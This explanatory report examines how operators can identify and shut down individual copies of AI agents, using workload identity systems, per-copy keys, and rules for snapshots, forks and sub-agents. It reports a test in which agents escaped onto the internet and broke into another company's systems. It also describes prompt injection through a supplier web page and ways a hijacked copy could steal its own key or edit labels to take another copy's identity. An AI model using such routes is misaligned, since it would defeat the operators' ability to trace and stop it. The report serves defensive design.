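# Individual identities for running AI agents and the choice of how many to shut down

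## Copies of an agent and the levels at which they can be stopped

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service to carry it out. Hundreds or thousands of copies with the same model and instructions can run at once, each doing its own part of the work. When one copy goes wrong, somebody has to decide how much to stop, and the options depend on whether anyone can tell the copies apart.

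Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent. Staff send in requests, and whichever copy is free takes the next one and places an order on a supplier's website. All the copies log in with the same password. One copy misreads a price list and starts ordering pallets of items when staff asked for boxes. The supplier's records show the wrong orders mixed in with hundreds of good ones, all from the same account. The company can stop the bad orders by changing the password, but that also stops the work of the other 999 copies. If it waits until somebody has worked out which copy is at fault, the bad orders continue in the meantime.

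A thousand agents is a realistic number. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on halting AI systems already in operation, describes a July 2026 test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out onto the open internet and 700 of them broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Commercial uses could be larger. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping site with thousands of personal assistants, each of which might exist for only a few minutes.

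### What copies share and what each has alone

The purchasing copies run on the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. They also start from the same instructions and have the same tools. This configuration of model, instructions and tools is an agent type, and an operator can start many instances from it.

Copies of one type of agent often also share their means of access, sometimes by design. In Entra, Microsoft's service for managing logins, an agent type corresponds roughly to a "blueprint". The blueprint holds the login credentials, and every agent identity under it inherits the permissions that an administrator grants to the blueprint.

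Instances can also share hardware. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a provider can batch requests from several instances on one piece of hardware. One chip may therefore be processing requests from the faulty purchasing copy, a healthy copy and a stranger's chatbot at the same time, and switching it off would interrupt all three.

Each copy has its own history, memory and current task. The misread price list sits in one copy's history, and the other 999 never saw it. (Had the mistake been in the common instructions, all 1,000 would probably be ordering pallets.)

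The model produces text that amounts to a request for an order, and a separate program, which holds the password, places the order. Perez concludes that because this program is conventional software, an operator can halt it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. Whether the model would cooperate with a stop or work against it is the separate question of corrigibility.

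### Where one instance ends and another begins

Copies of an agent can be hard to count. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for AI systems comparable to the tail numbers of aircraft. It defined an instance as "an abstraction that corresponds to a context window and an (initial) user". The context window is the text available to the model when it produces its next output. Under this definition, one continuous chat session is one instance.

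If the user asks the model to regenerate a reply, a new instance begins, because the conversation then has two versions that share a past and can continue in different directions. Neither version affects the other unless they communicate or change the same thing in the world, such as a bank account. Chan and colleagues treat mergers the same way. When software combines two instances, they count the combination as a third, since the originals can keep running beside it.

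The rule would apply to the purchasing agent more often than its owner might expect. Suppose a copy drafts an order, the connection times out, and the program calls the model again. There are now two instances, although the company's engineers would count one, and there may be two orders. When deciding what to stop, counting the instances separately matters only if both can still act, since a discarded draft cannot buy anything.

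The 2025 paper adapts the definition to agents. It defines an instance as the model and its basic supporting parts running for a particular user, with an interaction history, a set of available tools and a memory. Chan and colleagues compare an instance to a process in an operating system. Every running program on a computer has a process ID, a number that lets the user close one frozen program and leave the rest alone, and an agent ID could allow similarly targeted action. The comparison is good up to a point, but an operating system controls every process on its machine, and nobody has that control over an agent whose program runs at one firm and whose model runs at another. According to Perez, agents ordinarily run this way.

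It is also unclear whether a restarted agent is the same instance. Huang and colleagues define an instance by its state, memory and history "at a given point in time", but they also let a long-lived agent keep one identity through a restart if its core attributes and memory survive. The 2024 paper tentatively suggests something similar for saved sessions, on the grounds that earlier incidents help to explain later behaviour. This seems right for a faulty copy, because an engineer who ends the purchasing copy and reloads it from its saved memory also reloads the misread price list.

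A workable definition for what follows is that an instance, or copy, is one running agent with its own history, memory, tools and task.

### Passwords, keys and tokens

Most ways of stopping a copy involve taking away its access, so this section uses a few security terms. A credential is anything a program presents to gain access, such as the purchasing agent's password. A key here is a secret number that lets a program prove its identity without revealing the number, because others can check the proof against a matching public key. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation that others trust, that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. A token is a piece of data that a login service issues to a program, which the program then shows to other services to gain access, usually for a limited time. Authentication means checking who is asking, and authorization means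 deciding what that party may do.

In the purchasing case, the supplier authenticates every copy as the same customer and authorizes each one to order anything in the catalogue. Neither step identifies the copy making the request.

### From one order to a whole model family

The granularity of shutdown is the smallest set of instances that somebody can stop without stopping others. If the company can stop instances only through the password they share, the granularity is 1,000 instances. Better arrangements let the company stop fewer instances at a time, though some faults call for stopping a larger set.

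| Level | In the purchasing case | What the stop costs |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Somebody rejects a single wrong order | Almost nothing, but the copy keeps running |
| One instance | The faulty copy stops | Its unfinished requests and anything it held only in memory |
| An instance with its descendants | The faulty copy stops, along with any helpers it started | The helpers' work, sound or not |
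| A cohort | Every copy started that morning stops | The work of healthy copies with the same label |
| An agent type | All 1,000 purchasing copies stop | All automated purchasing |
| One operator's agents | The company's invoicing, support and security agents stop too | Every job the company has given to agents |
| A model | Agents at every firm that uses the model stop | Work with no connection to the fault |
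| A model family | Related models stop as well | The nearest replacements |

Rejecting one order requires a component between the copy and the supplier. Chan and colleagues (2025) describe an "oversight layer" consisting of a monitor that detects when an action needs outside attention and an interface through which a person or a trusted program can refuse it, much as a bank holds back a suspicious card payment. Refusing the action leaves its cause in place, however, and Perez notes that a program cut off from one tool may retry, substitute another tool or send the task by a different route.

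Most people who ask for agent identities want to be able to stop a single instance. In May 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies published guidance on adopting agents. According to CyberScoop, they recommend that each agent carry a verified, cryptographically secured identity and use short-lived credentials. If "each agent" means each agent type, the 1,000 purchasing copies can comply and still be indistinguishable. The same ambiguity arises with Entra. An administrator can disable one agent identity without affecting others, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. That stops a single copy only if the company gave every copy its own identity. Microsoft limits some outside management platforms, but not its own, to 250 agent identities per blueprint, so giving all 1,000 copies their own identities on such a platform would require four blueprints.

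Agents can also start other agents. A purchasing copy might launch three helpers to compare prices, and if a shutdown doesn't include them, part of the faulty job keeps running. Lineage is the record of which instance started or delegated work to which. Chan and colleagues suggest linking the identifier of each "descendant" to that of its "ancestor", but they acknowledge that a user can avoid the link by manually pasting the old instance's inputs into a new one.

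A cohort is a group of instances that share a label, such as a task, a customer or a launch batch, and that an operator can stop together. Stopping a cohort is useful when the operator doesn't know which instance is at fault but knows something about it, for instance that the wrong orders began just after the morning's batch of copies started. The label has to exist before the stop is needed. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which was the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so withdrew both models from everyone; Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The order concerned users rather than running copies, but the difficulty was the same: without the needed label, a stop aimed at a cohort became a stop of a small model family.

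Microsoft distinguishes between disabling an agent type's blueprint and deleting it. Disabling keeps every record, and an administrator can reverse it. Deletion also removes all the agent identities under the blueprint and becomes permanent after 30 days. Disabling is the better choice during an incident because investigators will want the records.

An organisation can also block all its agent identities from obtaining tokens. Microsoft advises administrators to try such a policy first in a mode that only reports its effects, because running agents may begin to fail, some of them quietly. These may include Microsoft's own security agents, which the organisation might want during an incident. Teams that can no longer use agent identities may also rebuild their agents under generic application identities, which makes the agents harder to distinguish from other software and may make the next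 incident harder to contain narrowly.

Only the provider, or whoever else runs a model, can stop it for everyone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026 that has not become law, would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop inference (running a trained model), terminate user access, suspend an account, user or "use pattern", and shut a system down. None of these actions targets a single running copy. A use pattern is in effect a cohort that someone defines after a problem has started.

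The point of intervention also limits how narrow a shutdown can be. Perez lists six: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, those servers' chips and the power supply. When a server processes requests from many instances in one batch, cutting the power cannot stop the purchasing copy alone.

### What it takes to address one copy

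An instance is individually addressable when somebody can identify it and act on it without acting on any other. In practice, this means being able to tell which copy took an action, act on that copy alone, and confirm that it has stopped. A company can have any two of these abilities without the third.

Suppose each purchasing copy runs as its own process on the company's servers. An engineer can end any of them but does not know which one to end, because the supplier's log shows the same account for every order. NCCoE's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), a slide deck from a US government cybersecurity centre, lists the loss of non-repudiation as a risk when agents use human credentials. Non-repudiation means proof of who did something that the party cannot later deny. Agent-specific tokens do not automatically solve this problem, since the tokens that online services issue usually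 identify a user or a device, as Chan and colleagues observe. The engineer could search by elimination, pausing half the copies, checking whether the pallet orders continue, and then halving the remaining suspects. With 1,000 copies, this takes about ten rounds, and the first round pauses 500 copies, at most one of which is at fault.

Suppose instead that every copy writes its number in the comment field of its orders. The log then points to copy 614, and a status page shows which copies are running. But if the copies run inside a vendor's service that offers one switch for the whole purchasing agent, and the supplier recognises only the shared password, the company cannot stop copy 614 without also stopping the other 999. This is so even though it knows which copy to stop and could see that it had stopped. The number is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can imitate a name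 in a request, as Chan and colleagues warn. An attacker who has the password could sign orders as copy 614.

Confirmation is the easiest of the three to overlook. If every copy has its own key, the company can withdraw the key of copy 614. When an hour then passes without a pallet order, the copy may have stopped, but it may also be waiting for its next request, or still have a session open on the supplier's website from before the withdrawal. Huang and colleagues describe an agent with active sessions at three services. Revoking its token at the central login server is only "step one", because each service must also end its own session and may have stored the old permissions. Perez would similarly require any public authority with power over all six sites to verify that the stop had taken effect at each of them. Withdrawing the key changes only what the purchasing company's login service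 will do from now on, so somebody has to check with the supplier to learn whether copy 614 can still order.

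## How workload identity systems name a running copy

Workload identity systems give running programs names backed by cryptography, so that a company's thousands of programs can prove their identity to one another without a person typing in a password. The best-known open standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is its reference implementation.

Suppose the purchasing company drops its shared password and builds an order service, which is the only program that can buy from the supplier. The service accepts requests only from programs with a SPIFFE identity. With the default settings, all 1,000 copies get the same name, so the order service's log doesn't show which copy is ordering pallets.

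### What a SPIFFE ID names

A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://acme.com/billing/payments`. Here `acme.com` is the trust domain, which is the organisation, department or environment whose identity server certifies the name. The rest is a path, and SPIFFE lets the administrator decide what it means. A path can describe what a service does, as in `/payments/mysql`, repeat a name from another system, or be a random string with the details kept in a separate database.

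A company can therefore name every copy, but the SPIFFE standard's concept of a workload is broader than a copy and very close to an agent type. SPIFFE defines a workload as a single piece of software, deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose, and allows it to comprise "multiple running instances of software, all of which perform the same task".

Giving every copy the same identity makes sense for web servers. If 50 copies of a web server keep no memory of their own, any of them can answer any request, and a fault in one is probably a fault in the code they share. But copies of an agent start to behave differently from one another as they work. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, an undated post from the software company Solo.io, describes a hypothetical trading agent with four replicas, one of which starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. Its permissions allow the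 trades, and the other three replicas are doing something else. Because all four have the same identity, an auditor can't use it to determine which replica made the trades.

### From registration to renewal

SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine. (The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.) Naming begins before any copy runs, with a registration entry on the server. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, an entry contains the SPIFFE ID to issue, a set of "selectors" (facts that a program must match to receive the ID), and a parent ID, which determines the machines the program may run on.

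The example in Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, has four conditions. A program gets the name `spiffe://acme.com/billing/payments` if it runs

- on an Amazon machine in a particular security group,
- in the Kubernetes namespace "payments",
- under the service account "pay-svc", and
- from a container image with a particular ID.

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines. It starts programs in small isolated units called pods and groups the pods into named divisions called namespaces. A pod starts from a packaged program called a container image. Any number of pods can use the same service account, which is an account for software.

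The next step is attestation, which means checking facts about a running program, such as its machine or container, before giving it an identity. SPIRE attests the machine first. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that on Amazon's cloud, the helper gets a document identifying the machine from Amazon and passes it to the server. The server checks the document with Amazon and issues the helper its own identity. On other hardware, a key held in a security chip can replace Amazon's document. After issuing the identity, the server sends the helper the registration entries for its machine, and the helper obtains certificates for them in advance.

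SPIRE attests the program when a purchasing copy starts and asks the helper for its identity. The copy presents no password and doesn't state its own name. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is calling and looks up facts about it, such as its user, container image and service account. If the process matches every selector in an entry, the helper returns the stored certificate and a private key. The certificate is signed by the server and contains the SPIFFE ID and a public key. The copy can now prove to the order service that it holds the name.

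These certificates last an hour by default, according to Vega. Nobody has to approve their renewal. *Solving the bottom turtle*, the SPIFFE project's own book, explains that the helper renews a certificate when less than half of its lifetime remains, then passes the new one to the program.

### One name, and sometimes one key

On Kubernetes, SPIRE's standard installation package gives every pod a name built from its namespace and service account, as SPIFFE's *Identifiers* sets out. All 1,000 purchasing copies would share a name such as `spiffe://shop.example/ns/purchasing/sa/buyer`. The order service would receive that name with both good and bad orders.

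Whether the copies also share a key depends on where they run and how the operator registered them. Private keys never travel over the network, Vega writes, because the helper on each machine creates them there. Copies on different machines therefore have different keys under the same name. Copies on the same machine may well share one. The helper stores a certificate for each entry and returns it to any process that matches, so if 50 copies match a single entry, all 50 should receive the same key. (Vega's account, which is older, has the helper creating a key when a program asks for one. Key sharing may thus depend on the version of SPIRE.)

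Operators can avoid sharing by registering each pod separately. A tool called SPIRE Controller Manager can do this automatically, adding an entry for each new pod that fits a rule. Its use is described in the documentation for Istio, a system that manages connections between services. If each entry matches only one pod, for instance because it includes the pod's unique ID, each copy gets its own key, though all the copies can still have the same name.

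If the 1,000 copies run one to a pod, with 50 pods on each of 20 machines, the possibilities are as follows.

| Registration | Names | Keys in use at one time | What a log of names reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for the whole service account | 1 | 20 | A purchasing copy placed the order |
| One entry per pod, default name | 1 | 1,000 | A purchasing copy placed the order |
| One entry per pod, run number in the name | 1,000 | 1,000 | Copy 614 placed the order |

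The middle row is the most likely to mislead an operator, because each copy has its own cryptographic key and so seems to have an individual identity. A service that checks and records only names can't use those keys to tell the copies apart.

If the order service also logs each certificate's serial number, an investigator can see that all the pallet orders came from the holder of one certificate. Finding the copy then requires a record of which pod received that certificate. SPIFFE's book recommends keeping such records as evidence for security incidents, in logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. However, an older version of SPIRE's server configuration reference lists audit logging as off by default. Certificates also change at every renewal, so a long incident may involve several serial numbers for the same copy.

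An individual name also doesn't help an investigator if the service that checks it doesn't log it. If copy 614 proves its individual name to the order service, but the order service writes only "purchasing" in its log, the investigator can't tell from the log which copy it was.

### Putting a run number in the name

Changing the name itself is easy. SPIRE's *ClusterSPIFFEID Custom Resource Definition* says the Controller Manager builds each name from a template, which can use the pod's metadata, including its name. The company could extend `/ns/purchasing/sa/buyer` to `/ns/purchasing/sa/buyer/run/614`. Solo.io's post proposes similar paths, ending in `/instance/001`, `/instance/002` and so on.

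The pod's name would be the simplest identifier to add, but a run number that the company's scheduling software assigns to each job, and keeps through a restart, better matches an instance as defined earlier. A pod may stay up all day and handle dozens of unrelated requests, each with a fresh history, and all of them would appear under one name. An agent that crashes and resumes from its saved memory in a new pod would appear under a new name, even though its memory still includes the misread price list. Using run numbers requires a new pod for each job, or some other way to change identity between jobs.

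The copy must not be able to choose its own number. SPIFFE's book warns that a selector is "inherently insecure" if the workload can manipulate its value, and the same is true of any value in the template. If the run number comes from a pod label and the agent has a tool that can edit labels, copy 614 might be able to obtain a certificate as copy 615.

Individual registration also takes computing power. According to SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE*, the server's use of memory and processors tends to grow in proportion to the number of entries. Its rough guidelines are two servers with one processor core and 1 GB of memory for ten workloads on ten machines; two servers with 16 cores and 8 GB for 1,000 workloads; and four servers with 16 cores and 16 GB each for 10,000 workloads on up to 1,000 machines. This is probably a small expense for a company running thousands of AI agents. A company that already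 uses the Controller Manager has one entry per pod, so a longer name adds no entries.

Rapid turnover of agents may be harder to handle than large numbers of them. The same guidelines list the frequency of registration changes as a factor in sizing, and the database is usually the bottleneck. Helpers fetch updates every five seconds by default. Even for an agent that runs for two minutes, software has to create an entry, deliver it to the right machine and later remove it. If the agent starts before its entry arrives, the helper rejects its request and the agent has to try again.

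Access rules are the bigger problem. The order service used to accept one exact name, but now it has to accept 1,000 names that change every day. Solo.io's post calls this probably the biggest question about individual names, but puts off answering it. The purchasing company has a fairly simple solution. Its order service can accept every name that begins with `/ns/purchasing/sa/buyer/`, except those on a short list. An engineer blocks copy 614 by adding its name to that list. This works because all the copies have the same permissions. If copy 614 may buy only printer paper and copy 615 only chairs, somebody has to write a rule for each of them or generate the rules from the job description.

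Not all software can apply such a rule. According to SPIFFE's book, the Apache web server can use SPIFFE certificates through an add-on program, but in that setup it can't restrict access to particular SPIFFE IDs. It would therefore keep accepting copy 614 along with the other copies.

The company could give each pod two identities, the shared name for access and an individual one for the logs. SPIRE supports this, although some programs can handle only one. But a certificate contains exactly one SPIFFE ID, so the order service would receive only whichever name the copy's program presented.

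### Can workload identity tell thousands of instances apart?

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung are more optimistic in *AI Identity* (April 2026), which surveys about 80 sources on the identity of AI agents. They separate the model, the agent (a configuration with instructions and tools), the workload (a running process) and the permissions a person has delegated. They write that the same configuration may run as thousands of workload instances at once, and that workload identity distinguishes these "without requiring per-instance enrollment".

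SPIRE's defaults do not support this. If one entry covers the whole service account, SPIRE does not enrol each instance, but it also does not distinguish between instances, except that keys differ by machine. If each pod has its own entry, the copies have separate keys, but the software has enrolled each of them. In both cases all the copies share the same name, which is the part that other services normally see.

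The claim is true in a weaker form. No person has to enrol each instance, and once an operator has changed the template, every new pod gets an individual name. *Default SPIFFE ID templates*, SPIRL's documentation for a commercial product, describes how an administrator who adds a cluster of machines can specify in a single command that names include the pod's name. The technology can therefore do what Otsuka and colleagues describe, for companies that configure it that way before an incident.

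### Service accounts and agent identity products

The older alternative to SPIFFE is a service account from a cloud provider. Like a Kubernetes service account, it belongs to whatever software the operator runs under it. Amazon and Google also let a program look up the identity of its machine through a local "metadata" service. According to SPIFFE, its own system can identify individual processes, while these services cannot. If 50 purchasing copies ran on one rented machine, the cloud provider would give them all the same identity.

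Products made for AI agents can name them more precisely, but it isn't always clear from a name whether it refers to one copy or several. In Microsoft's Entra, an "agent identity" can stand for one copy or for the whole purchasing service, depending on how many identities the company creates under its blueprint. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI agents, documents a way to identify them through SPIFFE and SPIRE. Its example ID combines a namespace and a service account, so copies running under the same account would share an ID of that form. HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and keys, has accepted SPIFFE identities directly since version 1.21, according to Otsuka and colleagues. It can presumably tell copies apart only if their SPIFFE IDs differ.

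Many agents also carry a user's permission, typically as a token under OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise a program to act for them. Two copies working for the same employee may hold tokens that look alike to the service receiving them.

| Identity | What it belongs to | Does it single out copy 614? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud machine identity | One machine | Only if the copy has the machine to itself |
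| Service account | Everything that runs under it, often one deployment | Only if the copy has its own account |
| SPIRE with default names | Every pod with the same namespace and service account | No |
| SPIRE with a run number | One pod | Yes, if the pod runs only that copy |
| Entra blueprint | An agent type | No |
| Entra agent identity | Whatever the company creates it for | Only if the company creates one per copy |
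| TrueFoundry's example ID | Whatever runs under one namespace and service account | Only if the copy has its own account |
| OAuth token from a user | One grant of permission, often for a session | Only if each copy gets a separate grant |

Few organisations have got as far as choosing between these. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. The rest let agents use people's credentials. Most organisations are in the position of the purchasing company with its one password, and even a name shared by all copies of an agent type would be progress for them.

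### What the standards bodies have drafted

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on workload identity called WIMSE. The group's draft *Workload Identifier* (2025) defines the identifier as an address-like string that "uniquely identifies a workload" and is designed to be stable. If a workload can have 1,000 replicas, as it can under SPIFFE's definition, one unique identifier can cover all of them. A stable identifier is easier to provide for a service that runs for years than for a copy that finishes in ten minutes, though a run number that stays the same for the whole run would arguably count as stable.

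WIMSE has also received a proposal specifically for agents, called AIMS. Otsuka and colleagues describe it as an individual submission that combines existing standards, with credentials that hold two identities and explicit management of an agent's life cycle. Its security sections are still marked "to do". A company could borrow ideas from it, but there is not yet a finished rule for when an instance needs its own name.

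The group's work on tokens is further along and matters for telling copies apart. Besides certificates, SPIFFE issues identity tokens for cases where programs can't connect directly. These are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If another program steals copy 614's token, its orders will look like copy 614's. Teleport's *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t*, a blog post by a security company, reports that a 2023 proposal to tie the tokens to a key was never added to the standard. WIMSE is now standardising a token that is tied to a key, and a program presenting it must prove that it holds the matching key. SPIFFE has added the new token to its specification as an optional feature that is not yet stable.

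The NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published a concept paper on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues report that the paper identifies five areas of focus but gives no guidance on implementation. They also list a separate NIST effort on standards for AI agents, which began in February 2026. Since the concept paper has no procedure for deciding whether replicas should have separate names, an operator has to decide based on what its own incident responders need.

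### A hijacked copy keeps its identity

Attestation establishes which program is running and where. It does not check the text an agent has read. As Otsuka and colleagues write, workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". Suppose copy 614 reads a supplier's product page and follows hidden instructions there to order by the pallet. This attack is known as prompt injection. The copy still runs from the same container image, under the same service account, on the same machine, so it passes every check it passed before, and the helper renews its certificate on schedule.

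Vega lists continuous verification of every workload "for integrity" among SPIRE's design goals. This verification covers attributes of the program and its surroundings. An operator can make it stricter by adding a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, so that a program somebody has tampered with no longer matches. A company could also fingerprint the agent's standing instructions, and Otsuka and colleagues list such a fingerprint among the typical ways to identify an agent. That would expose a change to the instructions but not the hidden text, which enters the copy's context later. The context has no correct fingerprint to compare against, because even a healthy copy's context changes with every page it reads.

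SPIFFE's threat model treats workloads as "fully untrusted" and uses identities to limit what a compromised program can reach. The danger is that a service may take a valid certificate as a sign that the request is sound. An individual name is still useful after a hijacking, because it lets the company find copy 614 and refuse its orders. But something else has to detect the hijacking, such as a limit on order sizes or a person who notices the pallets.

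A hijacked copy may also be able to give its identity to another program. SPIRE's helper requires no password from the processes that call it and identifies them by their attributes. Many agents have a tool for running commands. If copy 614 runs a command inside its own container, the resulting process has the same service account and container image, so selectors based on those attributes would match it. The process could then obtain the copy's certificate and private key and send both elsewhere. A selector that also requires the purchasing program's fingerprint should prevent this particular attack, because the command is a different program.

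Separate names offer little protection if an attacker takes over the machine's helper, because the attacker can then obtain every identity the helper manages. In the example, the helper manages the identities of all 50 copies on the machine, so the company would have to treat those copies as a cohort despite their separate names.

### Several agents in one process

So far each copy has had its own pod. Many agent programs instead handle dozens of conversations in one process, which switches between them while it waits for the model to respond. SPIRE's helper recognises callers by their process ID, so it would treat them all as one workload. The certificate request has no field for specifying which of the program's agents is making it.

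An operator could register several names for the process, and the helper would return all of them. The program could then use one certificate for copy 614 and another for copy 615. The order service would receive different names, which would help with honest mistakes. In an attack, the names would be weak evidence of which copy acted. SPIFFE assumes that workloads are isolated well enough that a malicious one can't steal another's credentials, but agents that share a process also share its memory, so one that can run code there can probably reach every key.

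The straightforward fix is to run each agent in its own process or, better, its own pod. This uses more memory and makes agents slower to start, and some companies will find it excessive for an agent that answers a single question. It makes most sense for agents that can spend money or change records, since those are the ones somebody may need to stop individually.

SPIFFE is developing another route, the Broker API, whose specification is not yet stable. A broker is a trusted program that fetches identities on behalf of others. According to SPIFFE, it can request one for a process or for any object Kubernetes records, including types the operator has defined. The purchasing company could create a "purchase run" object for each job and have the broker obtain a certificate for run 614, even if that run shares a process with 40 others. The identity server must confirm that the object exists.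 Once it is deleted, the server must stop issuing certificates for it and the broker must discard those it has. The format of the name is again up to the implementation. The broker would need to hold the keys and make each run's authenticated requests itself, because handing the keys to the shared process would put them all back in the same memory.

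## Per-instance keys and the time it takes to withdraw one

Suppose the purchasing company has given every copy its own name and key. When copy 614 starts ordering pallets, an engineer can withdraw its key and leave the other copies working. This works only if no other copy uses that key and copy 614 has no second key. The withdrawal also has to reach the services that receive the copy's requests, which can take less than a second or more than an hour depending on how they check keys.

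### Where the key is kept

It is best to create a private key where it will stay, so SPIRE's helper creates keys on the copy's own machine. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends a broker that gives each agent instance, when it starts, a unique cryptographic identity and a token limited to its task.

Letting the agent's own process hold the private key is simplest, but any command the agent runs may then be able to read it. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, ranks three safer places: a file with restricted access, the operating system's keychain, and an enclave, which is an isolated area of the processor. In each case the agent's program receives only a handle that lets it request signatures without seeing the key. With a file, this presumably means running the agent and the signing software under different user accounts.

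*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a stricter design that nobody has fully built yet. A separate background program, the authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware, with one key for each combination of agent and service. It treats the model and everything the model starts as untrusted. Before signing a request, the authenticator checks it against a "mandate", a signed statement from a person of what the agent may do. The software running the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so hidden text on a web page can't trick the model into obtaining a signature for an attacker's site.

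A hijacked copy can still get the authenticator to sign a pallet order if the mandate covers orders of that size. But it can't take the key elsewhere, and the engineer can cut the copy off in one place.

A proxy can do the same job for services that don't support agent identities. It receives each copy's requests and adds the credential. If the supplier accepts only one shared password, the proxy can drop copy 614's orders before adding the password. This works as long as the copies can't bypass the proxy. It also makes the proxy an attractive target, because whoever takes it over can place orders on behalf of every copy.

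### Borrowed tokens

Copies that work together often share files or notes. If copy 614 leaves its bearer token in a shared file and copy 615 starts using it, withdrawing that token stops both. It is worse for the engineer if copy 614 has picked up copy 615's token, because copy 614 can then keep ordering pallets after losing its own.

Credentials of this kind are common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. In 2025 and 2026, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' tokens and used them to publish itself inside software packages those developers maintained. It could do this because the tokens worked from any machine.

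Proof of possession makes borrowing harder. As *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains, the service chooses a message, the agent signs it with its private key, and the service checks the signature against the agent's registered public key. If the message is new each time, a recorded signature can't be reused.

An extension of OAuth called DPoP applies this to access tokens. The login service ties copy 614's token to that copy's key, and the copy has to prove it holds the key when it uses the token. Copy 615 can't use the token without that key.

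Copy 615 could still ask copy 614 to place an order for it. If both copies can access the same private key, the check can't establish which of them sent a request.

### A snapshot restored twice

A snapshot is a saved image of a running program's memory. Cloud platforms use snapshots to start new copies quickly, since a restored program has already loaded everything it needs. If the company saves a snapshot of copy 614 after it has logged in and restores the snapshot twice, both new copies have the same key, token and half-finished order.

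*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) points out that saving a virtual machine's memory also writes any secrets in it to storage, including secrets the programmer meant to control carefully. Restored copies can repeat values meant to be unique, such as request numbers. Encrypted connections can break or, worse, allow a form of replay attack, because the protocols assume that each client is a single program.

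Copies started from one snapshot could end up with the same key even if each creates a new one when it resumes. Programs create keys from random numbers, and according to *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021), the copies may start with their random number generators in the same state. Hardware support for random numbers helps, but according to the paper, software libraries may remain vulnerable. The platform should supply fresh randomness before any copy creates a key or, better, keep the key outside the saved memory.

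Ganesan's design includes a counter that can expose a copied key. Every signature contains a number that must be higher than the last one the service received. If somebody copies the key when the counter is at 40, the original and the clone will each send a request numbered 41. The service accepts whichever arrives first, treats the other as evidence of cloning and revokes the credential. Both instances lose access, which is reasonable because the service can't distinguish them.

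The counter detects copied keys rather than copied agents. If two restored copies request signatures from the same authenticator, it will number their requests consecutively, as 41 and 42, and the service will not detect the duplication. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for processes it launched, so it should refuse a restored copy that it didn't start. Ganesan acknowledges that this check is weaker on systems that can't reliably trace which program started which.

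Ganesan's rule is that an agent moving from a laptop to the cloud receives a new credential, not a copy of its old key. The same rule would suit restored snapshots.

### A forked agent

An operator forks an agent by splitting it in two, perhaps to try different approaches to a task from the same starting point. The 2025 zero-trust identity proposal by Huang and colleagues treats each copied or forked agent as a distinct instance with its own unique ID, which should also record its relationship to its parent. A fork of copy 614 might become copy 1001, with a record that it came from 614. An engineer who finds the misread price list in copy 614 would then know to check copy 1001 for it.

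Giving a fork a new ID is the right rule for tracing a fault, but it doesn't remove the old key from the fork's memory. The operator has to withdraw that key, or keep it out of the fork's reach, before copy 1001 starts work. Somebody also has to decide what each of the two copies may do.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why that decision matters. In its example, an agent is allowed to spend up to 100 units and has two successors. If each successor inherits the whole permission, the pair can spend 200 units, although neither exceeds its own limit. Splitting the permissions carelessly can also cause trouble. If one successor can read sensitive data and the other can send data outside the organisation, together they can send sensitive data out, which nobody authorised.

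Their solution is to divide the parent's remaining authority among its successors. If copy 614 had a budget of $100 and has spent $40, its successors share $60. A central ledger retires the parent and activates the successors in a single step, because a crash between separate steps could leave both generations able to spend. Restoring an older version of the agent creates a new generation with a new number, but doesn't restore the money already spent.

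Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases in each of two software arrangements. It made the expected decision in all 64 runs and passed 16 simulated crash tests. These results show that the rules are consistent and that software can carry them out. The tests don't cover actions that bypass the ledger, and the proofs assume there are none. A company that forks an agent would also have to accept that the original ends. To keep the original working, the company can restart it as one of the successors, with a new identity.

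### A sub-agent with delegated access

When copy 614 starts a helper to compare prices, the easy option is to let the helper use copy 614's token. The supplier then can't tell the two apart, and the engineer can't stop one without stopping the other. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends tokens that identify both the person who delegated the work and the agent doing it. Each further delegation should narrow the permissions.

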